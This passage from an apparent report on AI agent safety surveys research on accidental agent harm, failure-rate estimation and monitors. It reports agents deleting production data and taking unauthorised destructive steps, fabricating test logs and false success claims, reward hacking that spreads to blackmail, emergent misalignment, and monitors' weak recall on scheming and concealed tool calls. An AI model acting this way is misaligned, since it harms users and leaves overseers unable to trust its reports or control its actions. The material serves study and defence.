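| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

The gap between accidents and injections is wide for the first three models and negligible for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column covers other attack routes, on which the models did far worse than on accidents. Good resistance to injection therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe from other attacks or from a badly configured database.

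Prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody in practice. Most of those 72 incidents had no attacker. When a third model labelled them again without seeing the first labels, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, so the labels are not exact. Wang and colleagues also left out incidents with a malicious owner and incidents that nobody could reproduce without training a model. Those rules exclude many cases of deliberate misuse and probably most cases of poisoned training data, so the figures can't show that either is rare.

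Among the 72 harmful incidents, the most common root cause was a wrong target, such as the wrong database or file path (23 cases). Many of these would count as honest mistakes. Another 21 cases came from what the paper calls unchecked authority, where an agent did roughly what the user wanted but took a serious step that normally needs a second person's approval. In 10 cases the agent went beyond the scope of its task to reach its goal, which is close to an overeager action.

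### Which defences reduced the harm

Testers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of these, they wrote a variant in which the same harmful action took a different form. The table shows the combined results for all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the changed variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
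| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

The rows do not give a fair ranking of the defences, because the defences faced different incidents, some with attackers and some without. The rise in the second row, from about 4% of sessions to about 28%, is still informative, because many of these checks matched the text or form of an action and lost much of their effect when the form changed. An accidental failure can easily take a form that a rule's author never considered, even though nobody is trying to get around the rule. In the Replit case, a rule that blocks commands containing the word "delete" would not stop the agent, because the text of the command that wipes the records is only an instruction to run the tests.

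Confirmation has a perfect score, but the simulated user was unusually reliable, approving only actions that the task had asked for and never tiring of answering. A real developer would very likely approve a request to run the tests, unless it came with a warning that they would wipe the live records. Confirmation can also get in the way of work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, but on a different mix of tasks, so its effect on task completion remains unclear.

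Data-flow tracking follows information from its source and can stop an agent from, for instance, sending private records to an outside address. Its zero result is reassuring about leaks and many injections, but much less so about the Replit deletion, where the damage happened inside the database and no information needed to leave the company.

Wang and colleagues also tested warnings. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replicated incidents that it had repeated most often. Without a warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. The researchers then followed each tool output with a note naming the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit case, they wrote that the tests drop the production database. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%.

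The wording made a large difference. When a note gave the fact but not the consequence, the harm rate stayed between 58% and 82%. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the rate at 67% to 80%. Including a safe way to do the task in the project, such as a command that runs the tests on temporary data, barely helped if the task didn't mention it. Naming it in the task cut the rate to between 17% and 60%.

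A team can only write warnings about hazards it knows about, and a team that knows its tests wipe the live database should separate the tests from that database. Warnings are more useful where a program can detect the danger, or where the team can't remove it soon. For lasting protection, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials where the agent can't use them.

### What a catalogue of incidents can't show

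*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a larger catalogue with a different balance between accidents and attacks. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry distinguishes actual harm from demonstrated weaknesses.

| Kind of record | Records | With real harm |
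|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 92 failures without an adversary, 44 involve physical machines that do not run on generative AI. A generative AI system itself took the action in only 38, and 34 of those did real harm. Real-world attacks on the same kind of system did harm in 44 records. Accidents therefore make up fewer than half of the harmful cases here, whereas they make up 62 of 72 in Wang and colleagues' collection. The two teams searched different periods and sources and used different inclusion rules, so neither proportion can serve as the true share of accidents.

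An agent that almost deletes a database, and then stops, rarely makes the news, so the 87 out of 92 also doesn't show that accidents nearly always do harm. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry can't be used to calculate failure rates, mainly because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed safely. The registry would look the same whether 34 harmful accidents came from a million agent sessions or a billion, but the risk per session would be a thousand times greater if they came from a million.

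The records also depend on who publishes. Companies with good disclosure programmes appear more often, and one research site supplies the largest block of records. Of the records in which a generative system took the action itself, 24% involve real harm, but this share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. A single record can cover one lost file or a campaign with thousands of victims. Safeguards that worked seldom produce a record, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources give no information on how any safeguard performed.

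Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Real harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems but in 8% of those on assistants. Most of the records on assistants describe weaknesses that researchers reported before anyone was harmed, so the gap may be due more to how cases become public than to the danger of autonomy.

The registry is better suited to finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involved an attacker's instruction. An agent could pass all of them without facing a situation like Replit's. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose, but anyone can check this comparison by reading the test cases.

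### Failures that developers report themselves

News stories tend to cover dramatic losses, while software developers' complaints include smaller ones. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) began with 16,586 issues that users had filed on the code-hosting site GitHub about 13 AI coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity.

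One failure could receive several labels. In 221 cases the agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint, and in 134 it carried out a destructive operation such as deleting files without authorisation. More than 65% of the failures arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, so these tasks are a sensible place for an operator to start testing.

In one case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies and gave no warning. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. The agent went beyond what the job needed, but each purchase would have looked like a normal part of the work.

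Al Hasan and Biswas label 86 cases "deception", meaning that an agent claimed to have done something, such as reversing an unwanted change, without evidence that it had. They label 53 cases "fabrication", meaning that the agent also gave false evidence, such as an invented test log. They explicitly make no claim about the model's intent, so these cases are not evidence of deliberate deception. But the cases do show that an agent with no known hidden aim can give a false account of its work. A safeguard that checks such accounts against the actual files is therefore useful whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

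The study relies on user complaints, which often leave out the exact prompt and miss failures that users didn't notice. The 547 confirmed failures are about 3% of the issues collected, but that figure doesn't measure how often such failures occur in coding tasks.

### Tasks that succeed and still do harm

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark about unnoticed failures. It uses the term "harmful success" for a session in which an agent completes a harmless task correctly but causes damage along the way. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first, without adding them again if it runs twice. The agent prevents the repeat by emptying the second file, which leaves the first file exactly as the user wanted but destroys the original copy of the second.

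To build the benchmark, the researchers had a language model make small changes to ordinary coding tasks, leaving a detail vague or giving the agent more discretion. The model also wrote a test for one specific kind of damage. If an agent completed the changed task and triggered the damage test, the researchers kept the task as a candidate. Otherwise, the model could revise its proposal, up to a total of five attempts. The researchers selected 150 of the resulting 1,046 candidates using quality scores from two AI judges.

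They then tested four stronger agents that had not been used in the construction. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks correctly, but only 37.0% without the specified damage. Another 58.2% were harmful successes, in which the agent completed the task but caused the damage (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). GPT-5.6-Sol did best, completing 44.7% of the tasks safely.

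We can infer little about everyday work from these percentages, because the benchmark includes only tasks that had already led some agent to do harm. Human reviewers also judged only 84% of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid, which suggests that roughly one task in six has a flaw, such as a damage test that flags acceptable behaviour. Each test checks for only one kind of damage in the final state of the system, so it misses any other damage and anything the agent did and then undid.

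A team that already tests whether its agent's work is correct can easily use this method on a small scale by adding a test for what should have stayed the same, such as the number of live records, the permissions on a folder or the contents of the source files. In the Replit case, counting the executives in the database before and after the bug fix would have exposed the loss at once, even if the search worked and the agent reported success.

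## Estimate how often harmful behaviour arises on its own

Accident records can't give a failure rate, so an operator usually has to run the agent on many test tasks and count the failures. This works for common problems. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one session out of ten, thirty test sessions have about a 96% chance of including at least one such deletion. Rare problems are harder to detect because a company may test an agent a thousand times and then use it a million times.

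### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent does harm with probability p in each session, independently of the other sessions. The chance that n sessions all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the **rule of three**, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

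| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful sessions per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A failure that happens once in a million uses has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 sessions. Over a million uses, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

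*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day. With a failure rate of one in a million, it would produce one harmful output a day on average. About 37% of days would have none, and others would have two or more.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, which repeated runs of one task may not be. Suppose a team runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the agent does harm exactly when a task contains a certain hazard. Repeating a task then adds no information, so the team has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%, not 0.3%. Many real accidents seem to follow this pattern, since harm in Wang and colleagues' replications depended mostly on the situation. Testing more kinds of task is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones, although repeats are still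 needed to find failures that arise by chance in sampling.

### Forecasting from failures that almost happened

Most tests record only whether an answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its **elicitation probability**, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 500 can look safe in a test that asks it only once.

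If a deployment involves n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is the **aggregate risk**:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

The risk can be spread across many queries or concentrated in a few. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. If one query has a 50% chance and the others have a 1 in a million chance, the total risk is about 50%, nearly all of it from one query. A small test would probably not include that query, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how risky the worst queries in a large deployment will be.

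They first convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each score, they calculate S(ψ), the share of test queries that score higher, and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, Jones and colleagues extend the line to the point where S = 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and they assume the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, applies here.

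Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 and about 1.7 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, even though the test may not have contained a single harmful answer.

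### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries aimed at obtaining instructions for making it. The researchers could then forecast from a small sample and compare the result with the whole set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were between a tenth of the true risk and ten times it.

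Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were this close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they make a system look safer than it is.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes much less work than generating and checking whole answers. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce useful instructions in more than half of its answers.

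Another experiment had no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a company writes to set up a model for a job such as sales or health advice. It then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average. This suggests that the method also works for unintended failures, but a model may act differently as an agent with real tools than its multiple-choice answers indicate.

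A forecast that could be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction is often good enough for deciding on safeguards. An operator who expects one deleted database a year, when the true number could be ten, should clearly limit access to the database. If the forecast is one deletion in a thousand years, a tenfold error probably wouldn't change the decision.

### Cheaper ways to sample rare failures

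Estimating small probabilities by sampling takes many answers. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. With 10,000 samples, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

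Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate judge could inflate these results. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 10,000 harmless answers. The shares are therefore weaker evidence than they look, although their direction is believable. When sampling this heavily, a person should read the flagged answers.

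To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use **importance sampling**. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated risk = average of [P(answer, original model) / P(answer, unsafe version)] over all samples, counting harmless answers as zero.

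If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it without the developer's help.

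The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original, and a benchmark from November 2026 casts doubt on whether it does. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built *PosteriorBench* by sampling one billion short answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and labelling them for behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or an unexpected Chinese character. Its 21 tasks cover behaviours that occur in about one in ten to one in 100,000 answers. Because the researchers had real examples of every behaviour, they could check whether methods that use less computation produced the same kinds of example.

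No method was accurate while using little compute. Methods that wrote a special prompt or changed the model's internal activity stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Further training on real examples gave better results, but it needed about a million runs to match the other methods, because the researchers first had to find the examples by ordinary sampling. In one task, the real examples were normal explanations of an idiom that happened to contain a swear word, while the model with altered activity produced strings of nonsense.

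The low-compute methods also did poorly on two larger models, so the problem isn't limited to tiny ones. An operator has reason to doubt a very low estimate from importance sampling, since it may leave out forms of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces.

### Ordinary wording can change the rate

Small changes in a request can matter more than the sampling method. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to defeat the model's training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond when thousands of users word the same request differently.

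The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. Because they split the requests at random, most questions had reworded versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new questions would be harder.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* searches for wordings of harmless tasks that lead an agent to cause harm. Its system, AutoElicit, starts with ordinary computer tasks from an existing benchmark. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during a task and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. The agent then attempts the task, and the system uses the result to revise the wording, while checking that the request stays realistic and harmless.

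In one example, a user wants an account with restricted access to a server. After a small change to the wording of the request, the agent turns on password login for the whole server, which makes every account easier to attack. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, AutoElicit found harmful behaviour from up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. Some of the wordings that led to harm with this model also did so with other agents.

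These percentages are the share of starting points from which a determined search eventually found harm, so they don't tell an operator how often normal sessions go wrong. They also exclude simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because the study counts only harm that the agent took deliberate steps to cause. The results are more useful for choosing what to test. A team can reword its own common requests in twenty ways, including vague and hurried ones, and run each version several times.

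### Training on one fault can cause others

Some unintended harmful behaviour is common once training has introduced it. **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

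As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. It did so in 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

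To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of these models became broadly misaligned in a similar way. The researchers conclude that a model learns the intention its training answers seem to show, as well as their content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that training strengthens something already in the model. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

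A 20% rate of harmful answers is easy to detect with the right questions, since a sample of fifteen answers has about a 96% chance of including at least one. But a company that fine-tunes a model to write code will naturally test it on code, and may miss harmful answers to other questions. Betley and colleagues also found that misaligned answers were more common when questions required an answer formatted as code, like the training examples. So a test after fine-tuning should include questions unrelated to the training task, some of them in the format of the training data.

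Even a zero on the usual questions can mislead. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including discrimination, dangerous advice and deception, on 3,202 test items outside the subject of the training. For each kind, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

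If a model's rate of discriminatory answers rises from 10% to 55%, for example, the shift is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship to model size.

One set of wrong mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, but it raised deception by 0.31 on the same scale. Here "deception" means false answers to test questions, which are not evidence of a hidden aim. The insecure-code dataset also produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18.

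Some of the apparent misalignment may be lost ability. All eight models gave fewer coherent answers after training, and Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift, also scored more than six percentage points lower on ability tests. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Fine-tuning can change the failure rate by an amount that is hard to predict from the type of model, so an operator's earlier estimate may no longer hold.

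### Cheating in training can spread too

Few companies train models on insecure code, but developers often use training tests that a model can pass by cheating. **Reward hacking** means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave 103 coding problems with incorrect tests to Llama-3.3-70B, along with hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly every time by the end.

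The researchers then placed the models in 101 simulated conversations designed to bring out misconduct and in two office scenarios, where a model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misconduct rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. Those models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an overall misconduct scale from 0 to 1. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, models still cheated but scored about the same as those that had never learned to.

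Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model this more relaxed view of cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models trained without the documents. The model's stated views did not reliably predict its behaviour after further training, so an operator who wants to know how often an agent does harm should measure its actions and put little weight on what it says it would do.

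The spread may be detectable in advance. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a measurement, taken on coding problems, that rises about 40 training steps before a model starts reward hacking and about 45 before it gives more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A developer could check for this rise during training. A company that only rents the finished model cannot, so it must rely on repeating its own tests whenever the developer updates the model.

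### Inconsistent answers and long tasks

An agent can also do harm because it is unreliable, getting a task right several times and then wrong for no obvious reason. Researchers sometimes call this **incoherence**, since the errors vary between attempts and don't serve a consistent goal. Average accuracy can hide this unreliability. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will answer four questions in a row correctly only about 89% of the time (0.97^4).

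*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

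The best models could do almost all of the tasks, but not consistently. Given several tries, they solved every family of tasks at least once. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so agents that work from screenshots may be at particular risk, for example if they misread which of two databases a window shows. But the failure rate is probably lower in everyday use than in the exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions whose original version at least one model had already got wrong.

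The exam has only single questions, while an agent may take hundreds of steps in one task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, a task with 200 steps has a chance of

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

of containing at least one. The true figure could be lower, because agents sometimes notice and correct their errors, or higher, because an early mistake can lead to others. A team can avoid guessing by testing complete tasks of realistic length. Short tests of separate steps will reveal neither the corrections nor the chains of mistakes.

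### Counts from real use

Developers with large internal deployments can count failures in real work instead of relying on artificial tasks. Anthropic's figure for workarounds is under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. If a session has 200 completions and the workarounds are spread evenly, up to about 2% of sessions could contain one. A company's own rate is comparable with a developer's only if both use the same unit.

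OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents and had not detected any real case of sabotage or scheming. Using the rule of three to turn a result like this into an upper bound on how often such behaviour occurs requires the number of independent sessions and a rough estimate of how many cases the monitor would miss.

The remaining 0.1% of traffic, which was unmonitored, came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so it may not resemble the rest. At that rate, ten million sessions would include 10,000 unmonitored ones. An operator with similar gaps could review some of its unmonitored sessions by hand before assuming that they are as safe as the others.

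### When tests stop resembling use

All these estimates depend on the tests resembling real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. This approach is reasonable for accidents, as long as the work stays the same. If a company tests its agent on bug fixes and then lets it manage cloud accounts, the rate estimated from the bug fixes no longer applies.

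An inventive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. If one of 25 wordings of a request produces harmful behaviour, a user who picks one at random has a 4% chance of choosing it, but an attacker can try them all and then keep using the one that works. The average rate across users is therefore a very poor measure of this risk.

A hidden trigger is worse still, because more testing may not reveal it. Three million sessions without harmful behaviour would put the upper bound on its rate at one in a million, but if none of them contained the trigger, a poisoned agent could still do harm the first time the trigger appears.

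## Test whether monitors recognise failures without hostile intent

Once an operator knows roughly how often an agent does harm, the next step is to measure how much of that harm a monitor would catch. Tests with hostile behaviour measure only part of this, because accidents leave different evidence. An agent that does harm by accident writes no plan to do damage, and the command it runs may be one that developers use every day.

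### What the monitor has to go on

Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour and used cases from it to design the permission classifier, the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete a batch of them from the shared server. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Commands like these are routine, but in both cases the user had not clearly authorised that particular deletion.

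*Overeager Coding Agents* counts an unauthorised action as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data. A program can record what an action changes or reads, but it is harder to establish whether the user authorised the action, because users seldom list everything they permit.

A monitor may instead miss an honest mistake because it lacks a fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a project's old build files and then rebuilds the project. In one project, the command deletes only files that the rebuild will replace, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in that project defines the command's "clean" step differently. A monitor that reads only the request and the command receives the same text in both cases.

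On such pairs, the monitor can't do better than chance. If it blocks a share q of these commands, it blocks the same share of the harmful ones and the harmless ones, so

miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − q) + q = 100%.

Making the monitor stricter raises q, which catches more harm but blocks harmless work just as often.

Prompt injections tend to leave clearer evidence. For *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human reviewers judged that 1,000 of the actions did not serve the user's task. Of these, 562 followed injected instructions, 210 did harm without an attacker, and the rest were irrelevant but harmless. The researchers' best monitor caught 76.8% of the 1,000. Injected actions were the easiest to detect because the malicious text was on the screen, while errors that arose within the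 agent were harder to detect.

Harmful actions without an attacker were too rare to collect in large numbers, so Ning and colleagues made their own. They had an agent carry out a plausible unwanted step, such as deleting a file, and spliced it into a normal session. Real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these.

Results from OpenAI seem to show a similar gap. Its coding agent, Codex, has a monitor called Auto-review, which decides whether the agent may act outside its isolated workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections but only 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. However, the injection figure covers only attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering,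 the figure fell to 90.2%. They say that Auto-review allowed most of these extra cases because the harm wasn't serious enough. The gap may therefore come from the type of damage rather than the presence of an attacker.

### Failures missing from the training data

A monitor can also miss a failure because its training data contained nothing like it. This is difficult to measure with commercial monitors, which have trained on so much safety data that researchers struggle to find a failure the data doesn't cover. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes a restricted training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The set leaves out seven known kinds of failure, which the researchers used as tests.

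Their monitors are **guard models**, language models fine-tuned to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. The researchers set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. They measured **recall**, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The table shows results for a monitor built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The last column is for the same monitor combined with two anomaly detectors.

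| Test set | What the model does | Recall, guard model alone | Recall with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful answers like those in the training set | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | Suggests that it wants to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a jailbreak | 46.3% | 70.0% |
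| Scheming | Writes that it may be under test and plans long-term harm | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses tools improperly and conceals it | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or impossible tool call worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard model, but this includes the familiar harm. Its average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm is about 31%.

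The monitor missed nearly all the hidden tool calls, including those that sent private data to outsiders. It did far better on controlling behaviour, which shows in the wording of the answer, much like the harmful answers in its training data. Hostile intent therefore does not explain which failures it missed. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labelled "safe", and the monitor seems to have learned that they are harmless. A monitor trained mainly on attacks could similarly miss accidents.

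Average recall rose from 29.5% for the smallest Gemma model to 40.4% for the largest, but all six guard models, from two model families, scored 0.0% on insecure code. The researchers also tested whether more varied training would solve the problem. They added six of the seven kinds of failure to the training set, tested on the remaining one, and compared the results with pooling the alarms of separate monitors that had each trained on one extra kind. Training on all six together was clearly better for scheming and hidden tool calls, but little or no better for most of the others.

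Commercial monitors have broader training and probably do better than these. None of the seven test sets contains an agent that deletes the wrong thing by accident, so MOOD doesn't give a miss rate for that case either. MOOD is still good evidence that a monitor can score high on familiar harm and very low on something else.

### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

An **anomaly detector** checks whether a conversation resembles past safe ones, without judging whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues tested several kinds, and two worked best.

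One uses **perplexity**, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The researchers trained a language model on safe conversations and had it predict each new conversation piece by piece. If it gives the n pieces that actually occur the probabilities p_1 to p_n, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_n) / n).

A model that gives every piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Suppose 980 of a conversation's 1,000 pieces are this predictable, and the other 20 make up a strange tool call and have a probability of 1/400 each. The perplexity rises only to about 4.4, because it is averaged over the whole conversation. The method therefore worked well on sycophancy, where flattery runs through the whole answer, but poorly on tool calls.

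The other detector uses the **Mahalanobis distance**, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how widely the group is spread. The researchers recorded the guard model's internal activity on safe conversations, as a list of numbers for each one, and calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread. For a new conversation with activity x,

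distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

When x is a single number, this is how many standard deviations x lies from the mean. If safe sessions had an average reading of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a reading of 30 would be five standard deviations away.

Feng and colleagues added a weighted anomaly score to the guard model's own score, making the weight as large as they could without reducing recall on familiar harm. Average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with the Mahalanobis detector and to 45.7% with both detectors. On the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm alone, it rose from about 31% to 39% with both. In another model family, the smallest guard model with both detectors did slightly better than one about 20 times its size without them (36.7% against 36.0%).

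Adding a perplexity or Mahalanobis detector to the guard model also causes false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. In a test on safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data reduced its false alarm rate to 7.6%, with little effect on recall. An operator could make the same correction after adopting a new tool or programming language, provided somebody checks that the first alarms are false.

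Anomaly detection is poorly suited to catching mistakes made during routine work. In the Replit case, an agent that fixes a bug and runs the tests looks like thousands of safe sessions. Anomaly detection would be more useful for catching an agent that does something it has never done before, such as changing permissions on a server.

### Two stages of permission

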